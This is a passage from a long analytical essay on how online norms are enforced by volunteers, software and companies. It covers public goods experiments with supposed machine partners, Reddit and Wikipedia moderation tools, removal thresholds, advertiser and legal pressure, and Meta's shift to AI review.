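This result is some evidence against the claim that unsupported norms lapse when people stop sanctioning violations. People may follow an unenforced rule for some time out of habit and respect. But each participant did the task only once, and waiting 12 seconds is a small sacrifice. People might stop obeying if they met the rule every day and saw others break it without consequences.

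### Machines as fellow players

People might obey a machine's rule but cooperate less when they think there are machines in their group. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*. Nearly 2,000 people played a public goods game for 20 rounds in groups of four. All the players were human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines. This deception let the researchers separate the effect of believing that partners are machines from the effect of how real machines play.

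Players who believed this contributed less than players who knew their partners were people. The estimated gap was between 2.4 and 4.0 tokens a round in the basic game. Letting players reward each other, or letting them punish each other, raised contributions in both kinds of group but didn't close the gap. It disappeared only when players could do both.

The frequency of punishment can't explain this, because players used only 2 to 4% of their opportunities to punish. Makovi and colleagues suggest a reason they thought of only after seeing the data. Players who could receive rewards from supposed machines tended to cut their contributions after two or three rewards, as if testing how little they could give. When punishment was also possible, they stopped doing this.

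The deceived players also believed that the machines could fine them. When punishment was the only sanction available, players raised their contributions to avoid it by the same amount whether they expected it from people or from machines. A threatened fine therefore seems to work without a human behind it, which is consistent with automatic sanctions working mainly through the penalty. However, the supposed machines were fellow players with no special authority.

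People were less willing to reward a machine. When players could only reward, they did so at 73% of opportunities if they believed their partners were human and 47% if they believed their partners were machines. In a community with many AI agents, members might therefore give each other less encouragement, even if violations were still fined.

The gap may depend on how many machines people think are in their group. Makovi and colleagues told some groups that only one or two of the other players were machines, and those groups cooperated as much as all-human ones. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found the same with a real computer program. Its 236 participants played in groups of three people and one program, which the researchers described as either a person or an AI. Some programs always gave everything, some gave nothing, and some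 copied the group's average.

Contributions depended mainly on what the group had given in the previous round. The label made no detectable difference, and any effect was probably smaller than 5 tokens out of 100. It also didn't change what players later said about how much one ought to contribute. But players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the fourth member had done. Mutzner and colleagues accept that the label might matter if people could see each member's behaviour. People would probably need to see that behaviour to rebuke or forgive a particular member, so this experiment has little bearing on sanctions.

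### The experiment the argument needs

The argument about automation concerns cases where people enforce a norm themselves and software then takes over. None of these experiments followed that sequence. Stagnaro and colleagues came closest with their computerised inspections, but their players had no enforcement of their own for the inspections to replace.

A direct test could start with groups whose members punish free riders themselves. Experimenters would then give some groups an automated punisher, give others a human official who imposed the same fines, and leave the rest unchanged. Players in every group could still punish each other, so the experimenters could see whether they did so less. Later the experimenters would remove the software and the officials and measure whether players went back to punishing as much as those who had never had either.

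To test whether unwanted norms lapse, the experimenters would also need to make contributing pointless partway through some of the games, for example by cutting the common project's payout to zero. If the argument is right, players who punish each other should soon stop, and contributions should fall, while the software keeps fining people for withholding money that no longer helps anyone. Comparing the software with the human officials would show how much of this is due to automation. If the officials also kept fining people, the problem would be central enforcement in general, and replacing software with human moderators who followed the same orders would not solve it.

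## Field studies of online communities run by volunteers and software

Volunteers on Reddit and Wikipedia enforced norms by hand for years and then gave part of the work to software, a sequence that the laboratory experiments left out. Researchers could follow much of what happened because both sites keep detailed records, though neither introduced the software as an experiment.

### How volunteers enforce a norm

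Reddit is divided into discussion forums called subreddits, each on its own subject. Whoever starts a subreddit becomes its first moderator and picks the others. These unpaid moderators write the rules, remove posts and ban people, though company-wide policy limits what they can allow. In *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) studied 100,000 subreddits and found that rules had common features across the site but also depended on the community. Roughly half of all subreddits had no written rules. Seering et al. (2019) interviewed 56 volunteer moderators on Reddit, Twitch and Facebook, many of whom described writing rules in response to unforeseen incidents.

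A member who sees an insult can vote it down, answer it or report it. A report sends the comment to the moderation queue, which also holds anything software has flagged. The moderator sees the comment, its author and the number of reports, then approves or removes it. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators who together moderated more than 400 subreddits. Most regularly left the queue to read the surrounding conversation or look up the author's history. Some treated the queue as a daily checklist to clear, while others started with reports from people or whatever seemed most urgent. An author can appeal a removal by writing to the moderators, but the same team that removed the comment decides the appeal.

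On Wikipedia, almost anyone can change an article and almost anyone can undo the change, which editors call reverting. By custom, an editor who objects to a revert raises it on the article's discussion page, where the two sides try to agree. Editors also write the site's policies, and a proposal becomes policy only if enough of them support it. They choose the administrators, who can block people. A blocked editor can ask a different administrator to review the block.

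### Norms inferred from 2.8 million removed comments

Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, inferred Reddit's norms from the comments moderators removed. Between May 2016 and March 2017, they saved comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones had been removed. This gave them 2.8 million removed comments from 100 subreddits. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier on its removed and surviving comments. They then ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers to estimate whether the other subreddits' moderators would have removed it too.

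Comments that at least 96 classifiers would have removed pointed to eight norms common to most of Reddit, including norms against racist slurs and personal attacks. Another 21 norms applied in groups of subreddits, and 15 were specific to one or two. For example, moderators of r/askscience removed explanations based on half-remembered high-school science. Several subreddits removed comments that only thanked somebody. Moderators of r/AskReddit removed comments that cited Wikipedia, although no written rule forbade citing it.

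The agreement is between classifiers, which is weaker evidence than agreement between moderators. Half the comments in the test sets had been removed by moderators, and the classifiers averaged 71% on a measure where guessing scores about 50%. Three people then read samples of the comments to name the norm behind each of 100 topics, but they couldn't name one for 32 of the topics. A few of the local norms, such as one against "excessive hedging", may well be noise. The broader finding that norms differ between communities is more reliable, since it fits what Fiesler and colleagues found in the written rules.

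One of the eight common norms was against abusing or criticising moderators. Most comments that broke this norm came from members who were unhappy with how moderators had acted. Volunteer moderators can therefore hide disagreement with a rule as easily as a company can.

Moderators also leave most violations up. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimated that moderators of 97 popular subreddits removed about one in twenty comments that broke the eight common norms in 2016, and about one in ten in 2020. They may not have seen the rest, but they were more likely to remove pornography and bigotry than inflammatory political remarks, which suggests that they were partly choosing what to enforce. The first step of the argument about human enforcement depends on moderators making such choices.

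### A trial of posting the rules

In 2016 the researcher J. Nathan Matias and the moderators of r/science, a forum with 13.5 million subscribers, tested whether newcomers behave better when they can see the rules. For 29 days, software placed a notice at the top of some discussions, chosen at random. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice listed what moderators would remove, such as jokes, abuse and medical advice, and ended, "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion." The moderators hid the notice from themselves so that it couldn't influence their decisions.

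The trial covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) reports that the notice raised the chance that a newcomer's comment would follow the rules by about 8 percentage points, from 52.5%, and raised the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average. Matias's first analysis put the increase in comments at 38%, so its size is less certain than its direction.

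Newcomers behave better on average with the notice, but they post so much more that moderators have more comments to remove. If newcomers would have posted 100 comments without the notice, moderators would have removed about 48. With the notice, newcomers would post 170 and moderators would remove about 66.

Matias points out that the notice may have changed who commented rather than how people behaved. The notice also both stated the rules and warned that moderators would remove violations, so newcomers may have responded to what the community expected, to the threat of removal or, like the players in Fehr and Williams's experiment, to both.

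### What AutoModerator saves and what it creates

Reddit's best-known enforcement software, AutoModerator, applies rules that moderators write for their own subreddit. A rule might remove any post that contains a particular insult, or send every link from an account less than two days old to the moderation queue. The software matches patterns in text and account details but does not interpret their meaning. Reddit user Chad Birch built it to help him moderate r/gaming, and Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019).

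For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for more than a year and interviewed 16 others. AutoModerator spared moderators much repetitive and sometimes disturbing reading. Moderators and their tools removed 17.4 million posts from Reddit between March and October 2018, about 22% of all submissions, so few large forums could have managed without it. One moderator of two huge picture forums told MIT Technology Review that he would be lost without AutoModerator, although it can't analyze pictures and has to filter them by their titles.

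But the software also created work for moderators. A rule against an obscene word also removed posts discussing a politician's use of that word, and the people who had written them asked the moderators to restore them. Moderators had to find such mistakes, fix the rule and keep up with people who misspelled words to get past it. In interviews for *ModSandbox* (2022), a prototype for testing rules before they go live, moderators said they made most fixes only after a rule had gone wrong.

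*Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation* studied 156 subreddits and found that volunteers did about 20% more policing of their own after their subreddit introduced bots, mostly over rules that call for judgement. Software that handles spam apparently leaves them more time for disputes. The laboratory experiments had left open the possibility that volunteers would instead stop enforcing norms themselves. However, the subreddits chose when to adopt bots, and some might have done so when they expected trouble, which would have made their moderators busier anyway.

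Post Guidance, a newer Reddit feature, applies a community's rules while users are still drafting their posts. It checks each draft against patterns the moderators have chosen and shows a message if, say, the title lacks a required tag. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reports a randomised experiment with 97,616 users in 33 subreddits. Users who got the guidance had more posts accepted, and moderators had fewer to remove. The moderators had volunteered their subreddits or accepted an invitation, and some had help from Reddit employees in tuning their rules, so an ordinary forum might gain less.

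### Wikipedia's bots and its missing newcomers

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) examined whether newcomers had got worse or were being treated worse. They sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, and raters judged the newcomers' first edits without knowing the dates. From 2006 on, the share of newcomers who were trying to help held steady at about four in five.

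In early 2006, other editors or bots reverted edits by 6.1% of well-meaning newcomers during their first session. A year later, the figure was 18.2%. Over the same year, the share of well-meaning newcomers who were still editing after two months fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it didn't recover in the years studied.

Wikipedia had just acquired fast tools against vandalism, some of which were bots that acted alone. ClueBot NG, the busiest bot, scored edits with a machine-learning model and by 2012 was reverting more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. Other tools, such as Huggle, lined up suspicious edits for a volunteer to approve or revert with one click. By 2010, tools accounted for 40% of the reverts of well-meaning newcomers, and most of the newcomers whom tools rejected had been reverted by a person using something like Huggle rather than by a bot.

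Huggle users still decided which edits to revert, but they rarely discussed those decisions with newcomers. When a newcomer tried to discuss a revert in 2010, editors who had reverted by hand replied 56% of the time, compared with 7% for Huggle users. Another 918 newcomers tried to open a discussion with a bot, which couldn't answer. Huggle's interface also let users only accept or reject an edit, whereas an editor working by hand might have rewritten a clumsy sentence and kept it. Newcomers reverted through Huggle had little chance to put things right, unlike a rancher in Shasta County, who could fetch his cattle and apologise.

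The statistical evidence that the tools drove away well-meaning newcomers is weaker than the story suggests. Among 100,000 newcomers, being reverted by a tool roughly halved the odds of staying, on top of the effect of being reverted at all. But that group includes vandals, whom the tools were meant to drive away. Among 1,708 well-meaning newcomers the estimated effect was larger, but the margin of error ran from almost no effect to the loss of nearly everyone. Newcomers in later years were also more likely to leave even when nobody reverted them, so something else was discouraging them too.

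The rules also became harder to change over the same period. Editors accepted 27 of 217 policy proposals in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006, and by 2011 they were making only 16 proposals a year. Newer editors increasingly wrote essays instead, which aren't binding, and bots went on enforcing the formal rules regardless. This is evidence for the third link in the argument, that automated enforcement doesn't lapse as support for a norm weakens. But experienced editors also blocked change by reverting newcomers' edits to policy pages. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018), in *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, found that hundreds of wikis on another host lost newcomers and resisted rule changes in similar ways, so the pattern wasn't unique to Wikipedia.

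### What language models change

Most of these findings describe older software. In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia's servers, introduced models that score separately whether an edit does damage and whether its author meant well. Tools could then treat a beginner's mistake differently from vandalism. The foundation's newer Automoderator, which is unrelated to Reddit's program of the same name, reverts edits that a model rates as very likely to be bad. It runs only on language editions that request it, and their administrators can adjust it, rewrite its messages or switch it off. Editors can check its estimated error rate. In 2025 the foundation tested a small language model that detects promotional wording while an editor is still typing.

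In 2024 Reddit introduced a harassment filter that moderators can choose to use. It runs on a large language model and was trained partly on moderators' past removals. Such a model can often distinguish quoting an insult from using one, so AutoModerator's keyword errors are now a poor guide to what software gets wrong. Moderators can also write rules in ordinary words instead of guessing how people will spell banned terms. But a filter trained on removals from across Reddit will tend to learn common norms better than local ones, unless moderators can correct it. Better judgement also would not have raised Huggle's 7% reply rate. A language model could reply to every newcomer, but its explanation would help them only if somebody could still change the decision.

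Volunteers can also refuse software they dislike. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation paused a trial of machine-written article summaries after editors objected strongly. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan found milder resistance on Reddit, where many moderators ignore new features or keep using an interface that the company stopped updating in 2018.

### Volunteers compared with a central system

Unlike Reddit, Facebook and TikTok rely mainly on automated flagging and contracted staff, who apply one set of standards to everyone. Volunteer moderation fits local norms better, since a single standard has to either allow jokes everywhere or ban them everywhere. Central enforcement should be more consistent, because one classifier gives the same words the same score wherever they appear. This consistency is useful for threats, which mean much the same everywhere, but less useful for words that are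 abuse in one forum and banter in another.

Central systems are often faster than volunteers because they are automated. On Wikipedia, which volunteers run, ClueBot NG reverted vandalism in seconds. A community can have fast software and still write its own rules, so much of the practical case for automation does not support central control.

The main drawback of the volunteer model is the amount of unpaid work moderators do. In 2022, Hanlin Li, Brent Hecht and Stevie Chancellor used moderators' activity logs to estimate that Reddit's moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020, which would be worth \$3.4 million a year at \$20 an hour. The true figure must be much higher, because the logs leave out time spent discussing hard cases and much of the reading. A company that pays its moderators can at least hire more of them when the work grows.

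Members of a volunteer community also have more say, though how much depends on the site. Wikipedia's editors can propose a policy or help choose an administrator. Reddit's users can't vote on their moderators, but they can start a rival forum. When many members of r/marijuana came into conflict with its moderator, they moved to r/trees, which became far larger. In 2002, much of the Spanish Wikipedia's community left because they feared advertising, and started their own encyclopedia with the same text, as the licence allowed. People who leave Facebook can't take the site's text or most of their friends with them.

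### The 2023 protest

In June 2023, Reddit moderators protested against the company's plan to charge the makers of outside apps for access to its data. The developer of Apollo, a popular app, said the fees would come to about \$20 million a year and that he would have to shut it down. Many moderators used such apps because they found Reddit's own tools inadequate. From 12 June, more than 8,000 subreddits went private, most for 48 hours, so the public could no longer read them.

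Reddit kept the fees, though it exempted moderation tools and some apps for people with disabilities. It warned moderators who kept their forums closed that it could replace them. Steve Huffman, the chief executive, likened them to landed gentry and suggested that members should be able to vote them out. Some forums reopened with new rules designed to embarrass the company. Members of r/pics voted to allow only pictures of the comedian John Oliver. Moderators elsewhere relabelled their forums as adult, a category in which Reddit sold little advertising, and the company removed the moderators of several. In 2024 Reddit began requiring moderators to get its approval before making most public forums private.

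Hadfield and Weingast argue that an authority that depends on ordinary people to enforce its rules has to keep their support. The Reddit moderators' protest fits that account only partly. Reddit made concessions on the tools it needed moderators to have, but it kept the fees. It could threaten individual moderators because it expected other volunteers to replace them, and it later used its control of the software to make such a protest harder to repeat. But it still needed people to moderate. If language models come to do most of that work, moderators who threaten to stop will have less bargaining power.

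### The case against volunteers

Huffman had a point about moderators' accountability. A subreddit's early moderators can run it for years without anyone else's approval, and a few people have each helped moderate many of the largest forums. In 2025 Reddit announced a limit on how many high-traffic forums one person could moderate.

Elections don't necessarily prevent a group from taking over a community. For roughly a decade, a group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia, tilted its articles towards nationalist accounts of the Second World War and blocked editors who objected. A 2021 Wikimedia Foundation evaluation found that some of them had used extra accounts to fake support. Other Croatian editors regained control only with help from the wider Wikimedia movement. A central authority was useful there because the local enforcers had used the rules against their own community.

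Moderators can also treat users unevenly without coordinating. When they remove one violation in ten, which comments they remove depends on who happens to be reading and perhaps on whom that moderator agrees with. Justin Huang, Jangwon Choi and Yuqin Wan reported in 2024 that moderators on Reddit were more likely to remove comments opposed to their own politics. Angela Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues studied why volunteer moderators quit and pointed to burnout and conflict within moderation teams. If a forum loses its most conscientious moderators this way, those who remain may be the ones who most enjoy the power.

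### What the logs can establish

A removal log shows what was taken down and when, but usually not why. Chandrasekharan and colleagues couldn't tell whether a moderator or AutoModerator had removed a comment, so some of the norms they found may come from old keyword lists that no current moderator would defend. Their method also misses any norm that nobody breaks. If removals for an offence drop to zero, members may all have accepted the norm, or moderators may have stopped enforcing it.

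Researchers can narrow this down by having people judge comments that stayed up, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* did. Cause and effect are harder to establish, because communities tend to adopt software when they are growing or under attack, and growth or attacks alone could drive newcomers away. The trials on r/science and of Post Guidance avoid this problem by randomly assigning discussions or users, but they tested messages rather than a change in who enforces the rules.

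*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* describes a study in which researchers created six subreddits and randomly assigned people to them. Two were moderated for civility, two paid people to take part, and two were left alone. With only two forums of each kind, one quarrelsome member could distort the comparison, and four weeks is too short to show whether a norm would last after people lost interest in it.

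## Company records and laws that show who shapes automated moderation rules

Unlike a subreddit's moderators, the companies that run Facebook, Instagram and TikTok write rules for communities they don't belong to. If the fourth link in the argument holds, these rules follow the objectives of whoever designs and pays for the software that enforces them. But advertisers, payment companies and governments also press these companies for changes, and records of when the companies made them show how much influence each group has.

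### From written policy to removed post

Central moderation starts with a written policy. If a company bans bullying, its policy staff have to write instructions that reviewers can apply, for instance on whether mocking a politician's weight counts. Reviewers follow these instructions to label thousands of posts as violating or permitted, and engineers train a classifier on the labels. The classifier scores each new post from 0 to 1, estimating the chance that a reviewer would call it a violation. A large language model can work directly from the policy text, but companies also train such models on past decisions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used reviewers' earlier decisions on appeals for this training, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

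Software then compares the score with a confidence threshold. It removes posts that score above the threshold and may send those that score slightly lower to a human reviewer or show them to fewer people. A separate rule sets the penalty, which might be a warning for a first violation and a suspension for a fifth. The author gets a notice and can usually appeal to a person or another program.

People influence the outcome at every stage. For example, if most of the labellers live in one country, the classifier learns how people there interpret jokes. But the threshold is the easiest part to change, and changing it affects every post at once.

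### What moving the threshold does

Suppose users write a million posts, and the classifier gives 1,000 of them a score of 0.95, another 1,000 a score of 0.8, 2,000 a score of 0.6 and 5,000 a score of 0.2. The rest score close to zero and break no rule. Suppose also that the scores are accurate, so that 60% of the posts scoring 0.6 really are violations. There are then 3,950 violations in all, and the company can choose among outcomes like these:

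| Score needed for removal | Posts removed | Wrongful removals | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 1,050 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 9,000 | 5,050 | 0 |

The company's best choice depends on what each kind of error costs it. Let $W$ be its loss from a wrongful removal and $M$ its loss from a missed violation. If a post has probability $p$ of being a violation, leaving it up costs the company $pM$ on average and removing it costs $(1-p)W$. The company therefore does best to remove the post when

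$$p > \frac{W}{W + M}$$

The company should remove everything that scores above about 0.09 if a missed violation is ten times as bad as a wrongful removal, and only what scores above 0.91 if the reverse is true.

Both $W$ and $M$ are losses to the company. A shopkeeper who loses her account, or a teenager who reads the abuse, affects the threshold only if she can cause the company a loss, for example by leaving, suing or embarrassing it. A more accurate classifier makes fewer errors of both kinds, but the company still decides who is harmed by the remaining errors.

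In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported, based on internal Meta documents, that Meta banned advertisers for fraud only if its systems put the likelihood of fraud at 95% or higher. It charged suspected scammers below that level more for their ads. Meta estimated in the documents that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue. The company called the estimate rough and too broad, and said the documents gave a selective view. Meta would have lost revenue by banning an advertiser mistakenly, but most of the loss from a missed scam fell on the people it fooled.

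### Advertisers, card companies and app stores

Most large social media services don't charge users and sell advertising instead. Brands don't want their ads beside violence or hatred, so they press for stricter rules, a demand the industry calls brand safety. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest hate speech there. Facebook made some concessions, but its advertising revenue in the following quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier, because millions of small businesses kept buying ads.

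Boycotts do more damage to a service that relies on big brands. Elon Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue at X, formerly Twitter, had fallen by about half since he bought it. He didn't bring back the old rules, and in 2024 X sued a group of advertisers over the boycott. Advertisers can also protect themselves without changing the rules for users. After Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, the advertising agency Code3 suggested in a memo, *Content Moderation Policy Overview* (2025), that worried brands hire outside firms such as Zefr for extra safeguards.

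Payment companies have had more success because few services can do without them. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments on Pornhub after a *New York Times* column about videos of child abuse there. Within days the site had removed millions of videos from unverified uploaders. In July 2025 the online game stores Steam and Itch.io removed or hid adult games, including legal ones, under similar pressure.

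App stores have comparable power. Apple removed the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and readmitted it that spring once Parler had added automated moderation. After that, posts that Parler's software labelled as hateful were hidden in the iPhone app but stayed available on Parler's website. The app and the website had the same users, so the difference reflected Apple's standards rather than the users'.

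Companies also have commercial reasons to leave offensive posts up. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, wherever the company draws the line. The company earns money from that attention even if users later wish they had seen something else. Facebook responded by showing such posts to fewer people, which suggests that it saw some risk in giving users whatever held their attention.

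Companies also pay for human reviewers. In 2021 the *New York Times* reported that Facebook was paying the consulting firm Accenture about \$500 million a year for moderation. Software can reduce this expense even if its decisions are no better than the reviewers' decisions.

### Laws that punish one kind of error

In the United States, courts rarely make a company pay for either kind of error. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents people from suing a service over most of what its users post. It also protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. Companies therefore set the threshold mainly for commercial reasons.

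Congress made an exception in 2018 with FOSTA, a law that exposes services to liability for content that promotes prostitution or sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the vote, although most of them had nothing to do with trafficking. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once, so the risk of a case was apparently enough to change how services behaved. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required services to comply within 48 hours with valid requests to remove intimate images published without consent, and it protects services that remove too much in good faith.

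Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, was similarly one-sided. From 2018 large social networks had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint or risk a fine of up to €50 million. There was no fine for removing a lawful post. The law raised $M$ in the formula and left $W$ unchanged, so critics expected companies to delete almost anything that drew a complaint. But in the first half of 2018 YouTube removed about 27% of the items people reported under the law, Facebook 21% and Twitter 11%. These figures weaken the critics' prediction, but they leave out posts that companies removed under their own rules before anyone complained under the law.

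Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services to reduce the risk of illegal content and, since July 2025, to protect children from some legal material, such as pornography. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. A service must treat a post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer an offence, which is a lower standard than a criminal court's. The service must also consider freedom of expression and hear complaints about wrongful removals, but a regulator will find it harder to tell whether a company has done enough to meet these duties.

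A single government can account for most of the legal restrictions on a global service. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company restricted about 84.6 million items because of local law in the second half of 2024, and more than 84 million of them were in Indonesia, under rules that cover gambling. Meta applied these restrictions automatically, and officials could not have requested so many individually.

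### The EU's attempt to protect both sides

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which replaced the German law in 2024, also discourages wrongful removals. A service must give users a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts their content. Users can then complain to the company, which must have qualified staff supervise its decisions on complaints and can't make them solely by automated means. The first removal can be fully automatic. Users who lose can go to an independent settlement body, though its decisions don't bind the company. The European Commission can fine the largest services up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

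Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms for the previous 180 days, or 21 million a day. The platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

This 43% is a poor guide to social media because Google Shopping submits the large majority of the statements, nearly all about product listings, according to Maynard, who describes the database on a personal website. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that the eight largest social media platforms together submitted only about 630 million statements in the second half of 2025.

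Companies mostly enforce rules they wrote themselves. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions applied a platform's own terms and conditions and 1% concerned content reported as illegal, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These figures understate the influence of law, because a company can put a legal ban into its own terms and then enforce it everywhere. Still, the Digital Services Act mainly regulates how companies make moderation decisions and lets them decide much of what to allow.

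### Evidence of removing too much and too little

Users of platforms in the EU appealed 165 million decisions in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Settlement bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. But people are more likely to appeal when they think they are right, so neither percentage is the error rate for all removals. Many people never appeal, so the number of reversals isn't the total number of mistakes either.

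The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, reported in 2024 that between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments it sampled on Facebook and YouTube in France, Germany and Sweden were legal. These figures are weaker evidence of moderation errors than they seem, because spam is usually legal too, and page owners or commenters may have deleted some of the comments themselves.

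Companies also leave up posts that break serious rules. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, cites earlier reporting that Meta had left AI-generated videos of child abuse online after users reported them. A service can remove both too many jokes and too few of these videos because it sets a separate threshold for each rule and may have a much better classifier for one than for the other.

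### Meta loosens its rules

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed several rules, including some on speech about immigrants and gender. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) complained that governments and established media had pushed for ever more censorship. He also said that Meta would require "much higher confidence" from its filters before they removed a post (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*).

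Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* attributes the change to fear of retribution from Trump and frustration with high error rates. EFF, a digital civil-liberties group, objected that Meta was applying its new standard selectively, particularly by allowing more speech against LGBTQ+ people. If these accounts are right, political pressure shaped much of what users could say to each other, though users whose posts had been wrongly removed also stood to gain.

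Meta's figures show a trade-off between removing posts by mistake and leaving harmful content up. The company estimated that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta reported that by the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States by raising thresholds for removal, turning off unreliable systems and sometimes requiring several reviews. Over the same months, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%. Meta attributed this partly to people sharing more of it and partly to its work on reducing mistakes.

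Meta also began to rely more on user reports before acting on less serious violations, which gave part of the enforcement back to users. A rule against mild insults can now lapse in practice where nobody minds the insults enough to report them, as the argument expects of human enforcement. Automation can leave users this check on the rules, but only as long as Meta chooses to wait for their reports.

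### Meta replaces reviewers with AI

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for enforcement. Bloomberg Government named Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied reviewers. Meta promised that its rules would stay the same and that people would still make the most important decisions, such as those on appeals from users who lost their accounts. In one early test, the new systems caught twice as much sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and uses the system only once it consistently outperforms existing methods.

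In June the *Financial Times* reported that language models had already taken over half of the review requests that used to go to people. For some types of content, Meta expected them to handle nine in ten by the end of the year. The figures refer to review tasks, although the headline of *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) presents them as jobs. According to heise online's account of the report, insiders believed Meta wanted to save billions of dollars to help pay for its AI investments, but Meta denied this. Some employees thought the change was too fast and that Meta had too few ways to measure how well the models worked. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* also reports one insider's complaint that the models still removed or hid harmless posts.

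The following month, The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) summarized a *New York Times* report about Camille Hanson, who taught English from Portugal to nearly a million followers. Meta banned her accounts for alleged fraud, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't ask for another review. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking for explanations and human review of appeals. Meta replied that its older tools had made all five of the bans the newspaper asked about, so these cases provide little evidence about its new systems. However, The Next Web describes the rejection of Hanson's appeal as automated, which casts doubt on Meta's promise that people would decide such cases.

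Meta considered cutting many of its teams, including some outside moderation, by as much as 60%. It abandoned the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology fell short, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which summarises an investigation by Katie Paul of Reuters.

In November Aisha Down reported in the *Guardian* that Meta employees described moderation by "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Employees told her that the AI systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts they should have left up. One said it had become much harder to reach anyone at Meta who could fix a mistake. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that some also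 thought opaque systems could hide contentious decisions. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's services in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, though such counts also rise when more people hear of the group and send it their cases.

Meta denied political bias and said its latest tests showed that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average while finding 10% more violations. If both figures are right, Meta has done more than move a threshold, because moving a threshold alone would have improved one figure and worsened the other. The systems would be better than reviewers at applying Meta's policy to the posts in the tests. But an average can hide poor results in a particular language, and 13% fewer mistakes could mean a fall from 10 wrongful removals in every 100 to 8.7. The staff accounts come from a few anonymous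 people, some of whom may fear for their jobs, and can't be used to establish an error rate either.

Even if a system applied the policy perfectly, that would not show that users wanted it. As Meta replaces human reviewers with automated systems, fewer people remain who could leak a document or let a borderline post pass.

### TikTok under different owners

TikTok has also automated much of its moderation. In 2025 it said that software identified and removed more than 85% of the posts it took down for breaking its rules. In July 2026 it announced plans to cut 300 jobs, which RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) cites as an example of social media companies replacing moderators with AI. TikTok has different owners and a different history, so the resemblance suggests that scale and the cost of reviewers push companies towards automation whoever controls them.

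TikTok has no equivalent of the Oversight Board, the independent body that can overturn Meta's decisions, but ownership may affect the content of the rules more than such a board does. A US law passed for national security reasons forced TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to give up control of the American service, and in January 2026 a joint venture led by other investors took over moderation decisions there. Nobody asked American users what the rules should be when authority over their posts changed.

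### Where users can exert pressure

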